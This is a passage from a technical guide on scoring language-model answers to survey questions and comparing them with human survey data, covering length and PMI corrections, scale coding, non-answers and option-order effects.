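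Gu and colleagues object to character normalisation for yes-no questions because it changes the balance between the two answers merely because "no" has fewer letters. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.40 and "no" 0.50. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 0.44 and 0.56. If each log probability is first divided by the number of characters in the answer, the shares become 0.51 and 0.49, and the model's answer changes from "no" to "yes".

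### Subtracting the answer's score under a neutral prompt

Length is only one reason for an answer to be improbable. Some wordings are rare in any context, and others, such as "yes", are common in nearly all of them. The third correction measures this directly. The researcher scores the answer twice, once after the real prompt *x* and once after a neutral prompt *u* without the question, and subtracts:

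PMI score = log P(a | x) − log P(a | u)

PMI stands for pointwise mutual information. Exponentiating the score gives how many times more probable the answer is with the question than without it. Being long lowers an answer's probability in both cases, so much of the length effect cancels. This requires a second scoring run for each distinct answer.

Holtzman and colleagues proposed this remedy for competing synonyms. They used GPT-3 to show what it removes, with the sentence "The bar closed because", which could continue with "it was 3 AM" or "it was 3:30AM". These mean almost the same, but their log-likelihoods were about −16 and −20. When the researchers reversed the order and measured how probable "the bar closed" was after each explanation, both log-likelihoods were about −12. In theory, a PMI score is equivalent to this reversed comparison, since mutual information is the same in both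 directions. It therefore rates an answer by how well it fits the question and largely ignores how common the wording is.

In the income example, suppose that after the word "Answer:" alone, the model gives "strongly agree" a log-likelihood of −6.0, "agree" −3.5, "disagree" −4.5 and "strongly disagree" −7.0. The PMI scores, in the same order, are 3.0, 2.3, 2.5 and 2.5. "Agree" is the model's most probable answer to the question, but it now has the lowest score because it is also the most probable answer when no question is given.

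| Rule | Strongly agree | Agree | Disagree | Strongly disagree | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.100 | 0.606 | 0.272 | 0.022 | 2.78 | 0.64 |
| Per token | 0.292 | 0.394 | 0.177 | 0.138 | 2.84 | 1.00 |
| Per character | 0.257 | 0.251 | 0.248 | 0.244 | 2.52 | 1.12 |
| PMI | 0.369 | 0.183 | 0.224 | 0.224 | 2.70 | 1.18 |
| People (invented) | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.250 | 0.150 | 2.65 | 0.96 |

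The PMI mean is the closest to the human mean, but the PMI shares match the human shares poorly. The share for "strongly disagree", an answer the model almost never gives, rises from 2% to 22% because PMI multiplies its weight relative to "agree" by 33. PMI applies the same weights to every agree-disagree item with the same options and neutral prompt, so an unusual value under that prompt distorts the whole set.

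PMI shares describe how the question changes the model's answer, not what the model would answer, and they can't be read as percentages of anything. In an opinion survey, what PMI removes may be part of the result. A model inclined to agree with any statement has something like acquiescence bias, and subtracting its score for "agree" under a neutral prompt removes some of that bias. The human percentages still include the respondents' acquiescence bias, so the researcher is comparing partly corrected model answers with uncorrected human ones.

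The choice of neutral prompt can also change the result. Biderman and colleagues list an empty string, the special token that marks the start of a text, and a placeholder such as "Answer:". Holtzman and colleagues found that estimates made without context varied wildly, since models are rarely trained to produce isolated fragments. They instead used a short phrase from the end of the prompt, such as "because" in the bar example. If a different neutral prompt gave "agree" a log-likelihood of −2.5 instead of −3.5, its share in the income example would drop from 0.183 to 0.076.

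### Rules chosen for getting the right answer

Nearly all the evidence on these corrections comes from questions with a correct answer, and even there no rule is best everywhere. Holtzman and colleagues' results for the largest GPT-3 model show how much depends on the test:

| Test | No correction | Per token | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |
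| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |

They suggest that the wrong endings in HellaSwag are odd in themselves, so a rule that ignores how odd a text is discards useful information. On ARC-Easy, the right answers are often stock phrases, which favours the uncorrected score. They also suggest why per-token scoring works. Tokenisers tend to produce tokens of roughly equal frequency, so the number of tokens in an answer may roughly indicate how rare its wording is. Dividing by length would then be a crude version of PMI.

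In 2024, Gu and colleagues used this variation to set a standard, OLMES. They tested four rules (no correction, token normalisation, character normalisation and PMI) on 15 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and ten multiple-choice tests, to see which gave each model the highest accuracy. Character normalisation was best for all 15 models on HellaSwag, while PMI was best for all 15 on OpenBookQA. OLMES accordingly prescribes PMI for three tests, character normalisation for five and no correction for two. For BoolQ, a set of yes-no questions, they chose no correction even though character normalisation helped some models slightly, because they regarded that gain as an accident of how the answers are spelled.

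Opinion questions have no correct answer, so a scoring rule can't be chosen for its accuracy on them. High accuracy on exam questions doesn't show that a rule's shares are sensible either, because accuracy depends only on which answer ranks first. For example, per-character scoring could rank the correct answer first on every exam question and still give all four options shares of about 25%.

Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust under variation*, came closer to the survey problem because they could compare models with human choices. Their items tested understanding of irony, metaphor, humour and similar uses of language, with 20 to 40 for each of seven phenomena. They scored the answers of four models, all now obsolete, using summed, length-corrected and prior-corrected measures, answer labels and several other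 methods. Labels were best for three of the four models, and the choice of method seemed to matter more for the weaker ones.

In that study, methods with higher accuracy also tended to fit the human choices better. But people usually picked the intended interpretation, so a model that did so more often was bound to look more human. A survey question about income differences has no intended answer, so this reason for accuracy and fit to agree doesn't apply. Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested fit using only the proportion of people who chose the intended option. They left the full distribution over the options, which a survey comparison needs, to future work.

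### The Oslo study

The largest recent comparison of scoring methods is *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026), a University of Oslo study of which method gives the most dependable signal while a model is still in training. The study ran 80 tasks on successive versions of 26 models, each with 2 billion parameters and trained on Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish text. It varied eight aspects of the test setup, including the correction applied to the log-likelihoods.

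Their opening example compares six Norwegian models that differ only in their training text. One setup scored the answer texts without a correction and counted correct answers. The other scored answer letters with character normalisation and used the probability of the right answer. The model that came first under one setup came last under the other, and the setups ordered 12 of the 15 pairs of models differently. This gives a Kendall's tau of −0.6, on a scale from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones.

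We can't tell how much of this is due to the length correction, because the setups differed in five ways at once. A length correction also has almost nothing to correct when the candidate answers are single letters. The example shows that reasonable-looking choices can together reverse a conclusion.

For the effect of the correction alone, Qian and colleagues compared pairs of setups that were otherwise identical, on three criteria. One was whether scores rose steadily during training, another whether they stood clearly above chance, and the last whether the ranking of the models stayed stable. Each rule came first on one criterion:

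| Criterion | Best rule for the small models | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Steady rise during training | per character | 64% |
| Distance from chance | PMI | 66% |
| Stable ranking of models | no correction | 57% |

Over all three, character normalisation won 55% of its comparisons, a small advantage. The study also reports an average over all setups that use a given rule, which is 0.59 for character normalisation and 0.41 for both PMI and no correction. These averages are not a like-for-like comparison. In three of the four languages, the study's most informative metric, the probability of the right answer, was available only with character normalisation, which raises that rule's average.

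PMI's results were erratic. It won only 18% of its comparisons on the steady-rise criterion, and on distance from chance its share of wins fell from 66% to 17% in three larger models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers acknowledge that three models are too few to say much about size. They also note that their criteria measure how informative a score is during training, and that an informative score is not necessarily a valid measure of anything. A footnote is more useful to a survey researcher than the win percentages. In it, they explain that the scores are the model's true probabilities only without normalisation, and that with PMI the "probability" of an answer can exceed 1.

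### When the correction changes the sign

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, give the clearest example of a correction changing a correlation. They built two profiles for each of eight open-weight models with 4 to 235 billion parameters. The first came from the models' answers to established questionnaires about values and personality. The second came from the probabilities the models assigned to ready-made replies to 104 real queries, taken from chatbot conversations, Reddit and an advice column. Each query had five replies, and ratings from 681 people had linked many of them to particular values, such as benevolence or power, or to personality traits.

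For each value, the team averaged the log-likelihoods of the linked replies. They then ranked the ten values by this average and correlated the ranking with the one from the questionnaire. Their main analysis used summed log-likelihoods, and they repeated it with per-token averages. The figures are mean rank correlations over the eight models:

| Questionnaire compared with reply probabilities | Summed | Per token |
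|---|---|---|
| Values, 40 items | 0.31 | −0.04 |
| Values, 21 items | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Personality, 44 items | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Personality, 10 items | 0.11 | 0.14 |

The correction lowered the correlation for the 40-item values questionnaire in all eight models. In Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 0.45 to −0.27. The personality results changed much less on average, so a correction that barely affects the results for one set of items can change the conclusion for another.

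Song and colleagues' main conclusion, that questionnaires are a poor guide to how models respond to ordinary queries, holds with both summed and per-token scores. In both cases, agreement between the two profiles was well below the agreement between two questionnaires on the same subject (0.74 for values and 0.77 for personality). However, the summed scores show a weak positive relationship between the values in a model's questionnaire answers and the replies it favours, which disappears with per-token scores.

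It is hard to say which column is right, because the replies are long enough for length to matter a lot. In Qwen2.5-72B, the total log-likelihood averaged −161.8 for replies linked to benevolence and −196.0 for those linked to achievement. If a typical token lowered the log-likelihood by one, about 34 extra tokens would produce that gap. Song and colleagues kept the sum as their main measure because it gives the probability of the complete reply, and used the per-token average as a check. Choosing between the sum and the average could also change an item-mean correlation, but this study can't show by how much, because survey options are much shorter and it compared models with themselves, not with human percentages.

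### Choosing a rule and reporting the others

If the question is what the model would answer, the main result should use uncorrected sequence probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1 across the options, because they are the only scores here that remain probabilities. It is better to reduce the effect of answer length by changing the prompt than by correcting the scores. The prompt can list the options, and for models that handle labels well, researchers can score the labels instead of the full answers.

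When the prompt cannot list the options, for instance because a base model ignores the list, no scoring rule is neutral. Uncorrected shares are too low for long and unusual options, and per-token shares are too high for them by an amount that depends on the tokeniser. It seems best to keep the uncorrected shares as the main result and calculate the per-token and PMI versions as checks. PMI should be the main measure only in a study of how far each question moves the model from its default answer. Per-character scores can rank the answers to an item, with the reservation about "yes" and "no", but they should not be converted into shares or mean scores.

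Researchers should choose the scoring rule before they compare the results with the human data. With four rules and several possible neutral prompts, some combination will fit best by luck, and the income example shows how easily a flatter distribution can be mistaken for a more human one. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest registering the analysis in advance for this reason. If a team wants to choose the rule by its fit to human answers, it needs to do so on one set of items and report the correlation on another.

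A report should give the token count of every option, the exact neutral prompt if there was one, and the item-mean correlation and typical standard deviation under each rule. It should also explain what it means by "normalised". *Measuring the Machine* uses the word for rescaling across an item's answers, while many other papers use it for dividing by length. A study can do either, both or neither. If the correlation is 0.60 uncorrected and 0.55 per token, the choice of rule hardly matters, and the report can note this in one sentence. If the correlation changes sign, as it did for the values in Song and colleagues' study, the data do not support a claim in either direction.

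## Putting human and model answers on one numerical scale

Averaging option shares and survey percentages into mean scores takes one line of code. Most mistakes happen earlier, when researchers assign numbers to the options and decide how to treat non-answers.

### One coding for both sides

The researcher lists the options in order, decides which end is high and numbers them, on the income item again from 4 for "strongly agree" down to 1. If g(i) is the number for option i, s(i) the model's option share and h(i) the share of people who chose that option, the means are

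model mean = Σᵢ g(i) × s(i)

human mean = Σᵢ g(i) × h(i)

Both lines must use the same g. Survey files often number the options in the order they appear in the questionnaire, so "strongly agree" may be 1 in the data file and 4 in the script that scores the model. On a scale coded from 1 to K, subtracting each code from K + 1 reverses the order. Reversing an item for both the humans and the model keeps their answers to that item comparable, but it can change the correlation across items, as a later section shows.

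Many questionnaires contain reverse-keyed items, on which agreement indicates less of whatever the questionnaire measures. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) test whether models can stand in for the 263 Lithuanian employees who answered a 68-item workplace survey with 13 reverse-keyed items. They report that in the first version of their previous audit, they reversed the employees' answers to those items but not the models'. Correcting this error changed the ranking of the models, but not the main conclusion that models cannot replace human respondents. For one model, Jev 1.13, a regression fitted to its simulated answers explained 30% of the variation in real employees' performance scores with the correct coding and 3% without it.

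A model's failure can look like a coding error. On the reverse-keyed statement "I usually resist new ideas", the employees averaged 1.86 out of 5, while Microsoft-Decision-1 averaged 3.86. Reversing the human answers by mistake would have given an average of 4.14, close to the model's. But the coding was correct, and the model had answered most negated statements as if they were positive. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė recommend checking the coding on an item like this, where the direction of the human answer is obvious. It also helps to check several models, since a coding error would affect them all.

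### The human mean of the income item

Suppose a new survey, also invented, gets these answers to the income item: 30% strongly agree, 28% agree, 22% disagree, 14% strongly disagree and 6% refuse to answer. Dropping the refusals leaves 94%, and dividing each percentage by 94 gives the human distribution. The model's shares are the uncorrected ones from the earlier sections.

| | Strongly agree | Agree | Disagree | Strongly disagree | Mean score | Standard deviation |
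|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.319 | 0.298 | 0.234 | 0.149 | 2.79 | 1.05 |
| Model | 0.100 | 0.606 | 0.272 | 0.022 | 2.78 | 0.64 |

The means are almost equal, but the distributions differ widely. Nearly half the people chose one of the two "strongly" options, while the model gives those options 12% of its probability. The total variation distance is 0.35, so about a third of the model's probability would have to move to other options to match the people. The item-mean correlation uses only the means, so this item would count as a near-perfect match.

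The researcher should weight the survey percentages before any of this, though the model's shares need no weights. Suppose people under 30 make up 20% of the population but only 10% of the sample, and their mean on an item is 3.2, against 2.7 for everyone else. The unweighted mean is 2.75. Giving each young respondent a weight of 2 and each older one a weight of 0.89 restores the population's proportions and raises the mean to 2.80. To drop non-answers from a weighted survey, the researcher divides each option's total weight by the total weight of everyone who gave a valid answer. If young people also refuse to answer the item more often, those who answered will still include too few of them, and the researcher may need to recalculate the weights for that item.

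### Scales of different lengths

A mean of 2.79 on a four-point scale and one of 5.96 on a ten-point scale are not comparable as they stand. The usual conversion is the percent of maximum possible, which runs from 0 to 100:

percent of maximum possible = 100 × (mean − lowest number) / (highest number − lowest number)

The income item becomes 59.6 for people and 59.4 for the model, and the ten-point mean becomes 55.1. Simply dividing by the highest number would be a mistake, because the lowest possible answer would then score 25 on a four-point scale and 10 on a ten-point one.

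Without conversion to a common scale, human and model means can correlate just because some items have longer scales than others. Take two four-point items with human means of 2.2 and 2.8, and two ten-point items with human means of 5.0 and 6.0. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the options of every item has means of 2.5, 2.5, 5.5 and 5.5. The correlation is 0.96, entirely because both sets of means are higher on the longer scales. After conversion, the model scores 50 on all four items, so the correlation can't be computed.

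Some studies use a range from −1 to 1, which is the same conversion in other units, but it matters where the end points come from. *EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) compared 20 models with the World Values Survey (55 countries, 19 moral topics) and a Pew survey (39 countries, 8 topics). In the human scores, −1 means a behaviour is never justifiable and 1 means it is always justifiable. One of the paper's two model scores is the difference in log-likelihood between moral and immoral descriptions of the behaviour. The paper rescales these differences so that each model's lowest value becomes −1 and its highest becomes 1.

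This stretching is linear, so it doesn't affect a Pearson correlation, but it removes the meaning of the zero point. If a model's raw differences ran from −3 to 1, a behaviour that the model rated as equally likely to be moral or immoral would have a raw difference of 0 but a final score of 0.5, which would look like clear approval. Researchers therefore can't use such scores to decide whether a model is more permissive than a population.

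Even a proper conversion does not make two scales equivalent. Undecided people can choose the middle of a five-point scale and score 50, but on a four-point scale they have to pick a side.

### Refusals and "don't know"

Rescaling the model's probabilities to sum to one excludes any answer outside the list, including refusals. The survey percentages need the same rescaling. If the researcher multiplied the raw percentages by the option numbers without dividing by 0.94, the human mean would be 2.62, and the model would seem more supportive of redistribution than people are. Skipping the division is equivalent to scoring every refusal as 0, so the bias varies with an item's refusal rate. If people and the model both averaged 3.0 among valid answers on every item, the human mean would stay at 3.0 on an item with no refusals but fall to 2.4 on one with 20% refusals, so the human means would partly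 measure how sensitive each question was.

The World Values Survey uses negative codes for non-answers, such as −1 for "don't know" and −2 for "no answer". In *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*, Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues (2025) explicitly replaced these codes with 0 on a scale from 1 to 10, averaged the answers for each country and converted the averages to a range from −1 to 1. They intended to keep non-answers from influencing the averages, but 0 is lower than the lowest real answer. If the valid answers average 6 and 10% of people do not answer, the mean falls to 5.4. The converted score falls from 0.11 to −0.02, so a country that leans towards "justifiable" appears to lean the other way.

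Leaving the negative codes in place is worse if the researcher then reverses the scale, because subtracting −1 from 5 turns a "don't know" into a 6 on a four-point scale. *Synthetic Cultural Agents from Aggregate Anchors* (Gonzalez-Bonorino, Biriukova and Capra, 2026) now deletes missing codes before recoding, but an earlier version of the analysis recoded them first.

In *EvalMORAAL*, non-answers also become 0, but on the scale from −1 to 1, where 0 is the midpoint. This pulls every national mean towards the midpoint, especially in countries where more people decline to answer. If the valid answers average −0.8 in two countries, the one with 2% non-answers scores −0.78 and the one with 20% scores −0.64. The models had no comparable way to abstain, since the prompt called for a score between −1 and 1. The paper acknowledges that this coding biases scores towards the midpoint and mixes up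 neutrality with missing data, and it leaves alternative codings to future work.

Dropping non-answers from both the human and model data is the best default, but the prompt has to match the interview. If respondents saw "don't know" among the options, the prompt should list it too, and the researcher can then remove it from both sets of answers. If interviewers recorded it only when someone volunteered it, listing it would offer the model an answer that people were not offered. Leaving an option out of the prompt can have a different effect from removing it from the calculation. *Measuring the Machine* gives an example from a question about the importance of family. With all four options in the prompt, "very important" gets 84% and "not very important" gets 7%. When the prompt leaves out "not at all important", which had little probability, the figures become 75% and 15%. Removing that option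 only from the calculation would have raised both figures slightly.

A researcher can calculate how much non-answers could change the mean instead of dropping them. If all of the 6% who refused the income item would have strongly disagreed, the human mean would be 2.68, and if they would all have strongly agreed, it would be 2.86. The same calculation for the model, whose option mass was only 0.497, gave a range from 1.89 to 3.39 in an earlier section. The apparent match between the human mean of 2.79 and the model's 2.78 is therefore uncertain mainly because of the model's unlisted answers. Where "don't know" is common, the researcher can treat its frequency as a separate result and compare it between people and the model.

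### Options that have no place in the order

The Pew survey used in *EvalMORAAL* let people call a behaviour morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. The paper codes these answers as 1, −1 and 0, and also gives 0 to people who did not answer. A person who says drinking alcohol is "not a moral issue" therefore gets the same score as someone who did not answer. The score places both halfway between acceptable and unacceptable, although neither expressed that view. Someone who sees no moral issue in drinking presumably doesn't object to it, so their view is closer to "acceptable".

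The way "not a moral issue" is coded can reverse the order of two countries. In an invented example, 40% of people in country A find a behaviour acceptable, 30% find it unacceptable and 30% see no moral issue. In country B the figures are 50%, 35% and 15%. If "acceptable" is coded as 1, "unacceptable" as −1 and "not a moral issue" as 0, the means are 0.10 for A and 0.15 for B, so B seems more permissive. If "not a moral issue" is also coded as 1, on the grounds that these people do not object, the means are 0.40 for A and 0.30 for B, so A seems more permissive.

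No coding is correct for every purpose. A study of condemnation can avoid the problem by using the share of people who answer "unacceptable". A study that needs a mean of all three options should report the result under at least two codings. Dropping the option is defensible when few people choose it, but here it would exclude 30% of country A's respondents.

### Expected score or most probable answer

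The mean score of a model is also called its expected score, because it is the average the model would approach if it answered the item many times. A common alternative is the number of the most probable option. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested fourteen "decision models", which return a probability for each point of a rating scale instead of text. One of them, Jev 1.13, rated how often an employee can plan work to finish on time. Its probabilities were 0.01, 0.15, 0.53, 0.30 and 0.01, in order from "never" (1) to "always" (5). The expected score is 3.15, and the most probable option is 3.

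The extra 0.15 comes from "often" being twice as probable as "rarely". Keeping only the most probable option discards that information and makes the result jump when two options have similar probabilities. With probabilities of 0.02, 0.08, 0.46, 0.42 and 0.02, the expected score is 3.34 and the most probable option is 3. If the 0.46 and the 0.42 are swapped, the expected score rises only to 3.38, but the most probable option becomes 4. On the income item, the most common human answer is "strongly agree" and the model's most probable answer is "agree", one point apart, even though the means are almost equal.

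Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tried three ways to turn the probabilities into one answer per simulated employee: rounding the expected score, taking the most probable option and drawing an option at random. For Jev 1.13, switching from rounding to the most probable option raised the overall similarity to the human data from 0.681 to 0.786. That would have moved it from 27th to 5th place in a ranking with 47 text-generating models, although most of the gain came from the noisiest part of the measure. They advise choosing the method before looking at the scores. Rounding also made the answer distributions less like the human ones. The Jensen-Shannon divergence from the human answers, which is 0 for identical distributions, was 0.04 to 0.16 for the models' average probabilities and 0.22 to 0.41 for the rounded answers.

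An item-mean correlation does not use individual answers, so there is no reason to round the model's expected score. The unrounded score is the counterpart of the human mean, which is an average over all answers.

The expected score also avoids random variation between runs. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, used it for the Political Compass Test, which places people on an economic and a social axis according to their answers to 62 statements. They worked out the test's unpublished scoring weights by submitting 372 random sets of answers. If a respondent answered at random, the economic score would vary between runs with a standard deviation of about two points on a scale from −10 to 10.

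A score near the middle can have several causes. Debevc and colleagues warn that random guessing leads to the centre of the compass, as does always picking the first option, because their design rotates the order of the options. A reader could mistake either result for political moderation. Likewise, an expected score of 50 out of 100 can come from a model that favours moderate answers, one that splits its probability between the extremes, or one whose answers don't depend on the question. The option shares distinguish the second case from the others, but separating the first from the third requires changing the wording and order of the options.

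### The equal-spacing assumption

Numbering the options 4, 3, 2 and 1 assumes equal steps between them, but an ordinal scale guarantees only their order, as *Ordinal data, metadata, and models* (2021), a statistician's blog post, points out. The numbers 5, 3, 2 and 1 would respect the data equally well. The two numberings can disagree about which of two groups is more in favour:

| | Strongly agree | Agree | Disagree | Strongly disagree | Mean with 4, 3, 2, 1 | Mean with 5, 3, 2, 1 |
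|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2.70 | 2.80 |
| Group B | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 2.65 | 3.05 |

Rewriting the mean shows when such a reversal is possible. With the options numbered from the lowest (1) to the highest (K),

mean = g(1) + Σ [g(k) − g(k−1)] × (share of answers at option k or higher), for k = 2 to K

The mean is therefore a weighted sum of cumulative shares, where each weight is the distance between two neighbouring options. Equal spacing gives every share the same weight. In group A, 90% of people choose "disagree" or higher, 70% choose "agree" or higher and 10% choose "strongly agree". In group B, the figures are 70%, 55% and 40%. A has the larger share at the first two steps and B at the third, so which group has the higher mean depends on the spacing between options. If one group had the larger share at all three steps, it would have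 the higher mean under any numbering that keeps the options in order.

The income item has the same problem, because the near tie between the two means depends on equally spaced scores. On a scale of 4, 3, 2 and 1, more of the model's answers than people's score at least 2 (98% against 85%) and at least 3 (71% against 62%), but fewer score 4 (10% against 32%). Changing the scores to 5, 3, 2 and 1 gives people the higher mean, 3.11 against 2.88. Changing them to 4, 3, 2 and 0 gives the model the higher mean, 2.76 against 2.64.

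Liddell and Kruschke, in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, argue against averaging ordinal data, showing that it can produce differences that do not exist, miss real ones and reverse the order of two groups. They add that analysing the averages does not reliably reveal these errors. Kruschke's blog post of the same title (2018) gives an example using viewers' ratings of two films. Treating the ratings as ordinary numbers gave a strong difference in one direction, while a model designed for ordered categories gave a strong difference in the other. The ordered-category model also fitted the ratings much better.

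Defenders of averaging reply that studies going back to the 1930s have found common statistical methods robust to this kind of violation. Means are also easy to understand, and in many datasets any reasonable numbering leads to the same conclusion. This defence works well for two groups of people with similarly spread answers, because one group's cumulative shares are then usually ahead at every point on the scale. It is weaker for comparisons between people and models, because models often concentrate their answers far more than people do, and such differences in spread can make the cumulative shares cross. The item-mean correlation is less sensitive to the numbering than a direct comparison of two means, since it compares items with each other separately for people and for the model. It can still change with the numbering if some items divide opinion and others do not.

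A rank correlation still depends on the assumption of equal spacing, because the researcher has already used that assumption to calculate the item means being ranked. A simple check is to recompute the results with a few other numberings, such as 5, 3, 2, 1 and 4, 3, 2, 0, and see whether the conclusion changes.

### Cumulative shares and ordered-probit models

The simplest way to avoid assuming a spacing between answer options is to compare cumulative shares. For the income item, 62% of people agree or strongly agree, compared with 71% for the model. A researcher can correlate these percentages across items instead of the means. However, the percentages depend on where the scale is cut and don't show how strongly people agree. Reporting the share at every cut keeps all the information but requires three numbers for each four-option item.

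An ordered-probit model estimates the spacing from the data. It assumes that each answer comes from an unobserved opinion on a continuous scale, that these opinions follow a normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that fixed thresholds divide the scale into the answer options:

P(option k or lower) = Φ((τₖ − μ) / σ)

Here τₖ is the threshold between option k and the next one up, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If people's opinions on the income item have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the thresholds that match their answers are −1.04, −0.30 and 0.47. With the same thresholds, a mean of about −0.1 and a standard deviation of about 0.45 fit the model's shares best. The model's answers are therefore slightly less favourable to redistribution than the people's, and less than half as spread out. The mean scores of 2.78 and 2.79 don't show either difference.

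In *Ordinal Regression Models in Psychology*, Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) explain this type of model, which they call cumulative, and two others. A sequential model treats an answer as the result of moving up the scale one option at a time. An adjacent-category model compares each option with its neighbour.

These methods replace equal spacing with other assumptions. One is that opinions follow a normal curve. If two groups differ in spread, stretching one end of the unobserved scale can still reverse the order of their means. Using the same thresholds for people and the model assumes that "strongly agree" requires an equally strong opinion from both. It is also unclear what σ describes for a language model, because it then reflects only how a single system divides its probability among the answers, not disagreement between individuals as it does for people. For a study of hundreds of items,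 it seems reasonable to keep the mean as the main score, report the cumulative shares beside it, and fit an ordered model if the two disagree.

### The World Values benchmark

The comparison in Rebecca Johnson's doctoral thesis, *Measuring the Machine*, involved many of these decisions. Johnson built the World Values Benchmark at Google in 2022 and used it to test PaLM, a Google model that is no longer available. For each survey item, Johnson calculated option shares from the answer texts and averaged them over 6 to 20 versions of the question, such as "How much does family matter in your life?"

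PaLM's probabilities over ten-point scales were noisy and sometimes collapsed to the extremes, so Johnson merged the ten points into two categories, positive and negative, and did the same with the human answers. With two categories, the mean is a percentage and doesn't depend on an assumed spacing between answer options. But much of the detail is lost. If the cut is between 5 and 6, a country where everyone answers 1 and a country where everyone answers 5 both score 0% on whether abortion is justifiable.

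PaLM also gave high scores to positive answers such as "very important" whatever the question. Johnson divided each option's score by its probability in a neutral context, much like the PMI correction in the previous section. One passage of the thesis describes only this division, but another describes replacing the model's general tendency towards each answer with human frequencies from the World Values Survey. That version would move the model's shares towards the data used to judge them, so any improvement in the match would come partly from using that data in the correction.

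The benchmark compares distributions country by country instead of correlating means. It also places the model on a cultural map whose axes run from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression values. The processing steps changed the model's position considerably. For the larger version of PaLM, the score on the traditional-secular axis was 0.35 with a single phrasing, 0.60 after averaging over phrasings and 0.78 after the correction for favoured answers. The final position was close to Spain and Luxembourg, but on several items, including abortion and belief in hell, the nearest country was the United States.

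## Testing whether the scores depend on format, order and wording

The model's mean of 2.78 on the income item comes from one prompt, with one wording and one order of options. If listing "strongly disagree" first would have lowered the mean to 2.4, then the mean depends on the questionnaire's layout as well as on the model. A researcher can test for such effects before looking at any human data by changing one feature of the prompt at a time and scoring the items again.

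| What changes | What stays fixed | What to report | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | Question, option texts, letters running from A downwards | Mean score in each order | Means rise when the high end of the scale comes first |
| Labels (letters, numbers or full text) | Question, option texts and their order | Average difference and correlation between the two sets of item means | Items change rank between formats |
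| Direction of the numbering (1 instead of 4 for "strongly agree") | Question, option texts and their printed order | Difference in means after recoding | The model favours a number whatever it stands for |
| Wording of the question | Meaning, options, order and labels | Spread of an item's mean across wordings, beside the spread between items | The two spreads are similar |
| Scored probabilities or written answers | The whole prompt | Share of items with different top answers, and the refusal rate | Frequent mismatches, or refusals where the scores show an opinion |

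The first three checks need both an average difference and a correlation. If a new format adds half a point to every item's score, the correlation between the formats is still 1. If the scores rise on half the items and fall on the other half, the average difference can be zero.

When a model's answers vary from run to run, the researcher also needs to know how often they change with an identical prompt. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) measured this for a decision model that chooses between pairs of statements. Repeating 493 requests changed the winner 1.4% of the time, while swapping the two statements changed it in almost 9% of pairs. Order therefore affected the model's choices, but it had little effect on the final scale, since the scores from the two orders correlated at 0.982.

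### How a preference for the first option moves the mean

Suppose the model's shares for the income item would be 0.10, 0.60, 0.25 and 0.05 if order had no influence. Suppose also that the model gives a fifth of its probability to whichever option comes first and divides the rest according to content.

| Order of the options | Strongly agree | Agree | Disagree | Strongly disagree | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
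| No influence of order | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 2.75 |
| "Strongly agree" first | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 3.00 |
| "Strongly disagree" first | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 2.40 |
| Average of these two orders | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 2.70 |
| Average of all possible orders | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 2.70 |

Reversing the list moves the mean by 0.60, a fifth of the distance between the lowest and highest scores. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found a real effect of about this size in a small model, Phi-3-mini, where reversing the options made an average difference of about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

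This bias can distort the correlation between human and model item means. Two items with the same underlying mean would score 0.60 apart if one listed agreement first and the other listed disagreement first. People filling in written questionnaires also tend to favour options near the top, so the layout could push the human and model means in the same direction and produce a correlation unrelated to the items' content. If a pollster reversed the options for half the sample, the fair comparison is with the model's average over both orders.

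Averaging the original and reversed orders is enough to cancel the direction of a bias like this one in the mean score. The extra probability goes to opposite ends of the scale in the two orders, so it averages out at the midpoint. The shares need more orders, because the two-order average still gives "strongly disagree" 0.14, compared with 0.09 over all orders.

However, averaging only spreads the biased part of the probability evenly over the options. If *b* is the part that depends on position,

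average mean = (1 − b) × mean without the bias + b × midpoint of the scale

With *b* at 0.2, this gives 2.70. With *b* at 0.9, the shares over all orders are 0.235, 0.285, 0.25 and 0.23, and the mean is 2.525. The question has almost no effect on the model's answers in this second case, yet the figures look like a balanced view of redistribution. The means for the separate orders, 3.88 and 1.18, show the problem. A report should therefore give the results for each order as well as the average.

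### Forty-three models and the US census

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, found near-uniform averages in a test of 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The models answered 25 questions on subjects such as sex, health insurance and income from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year. The prompts and letter scoring followed OpinionQA, and the comparison data came from about 3.2 million people.

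To measure how evenly a distribution spreads over *k* options, they used normalised entropy, which is 0 if one option has all the probability and 1 if all options are equal:

normalised entropy = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ / log k

People's answers had very different entropies on different questions. They split almost evenly on sex, while most answered "no" to whether they had given birth in the past year. A base model's entropy hardly depended on the question, but it rose with the size of the model. The team suspected a preference for certain letters and measured it as

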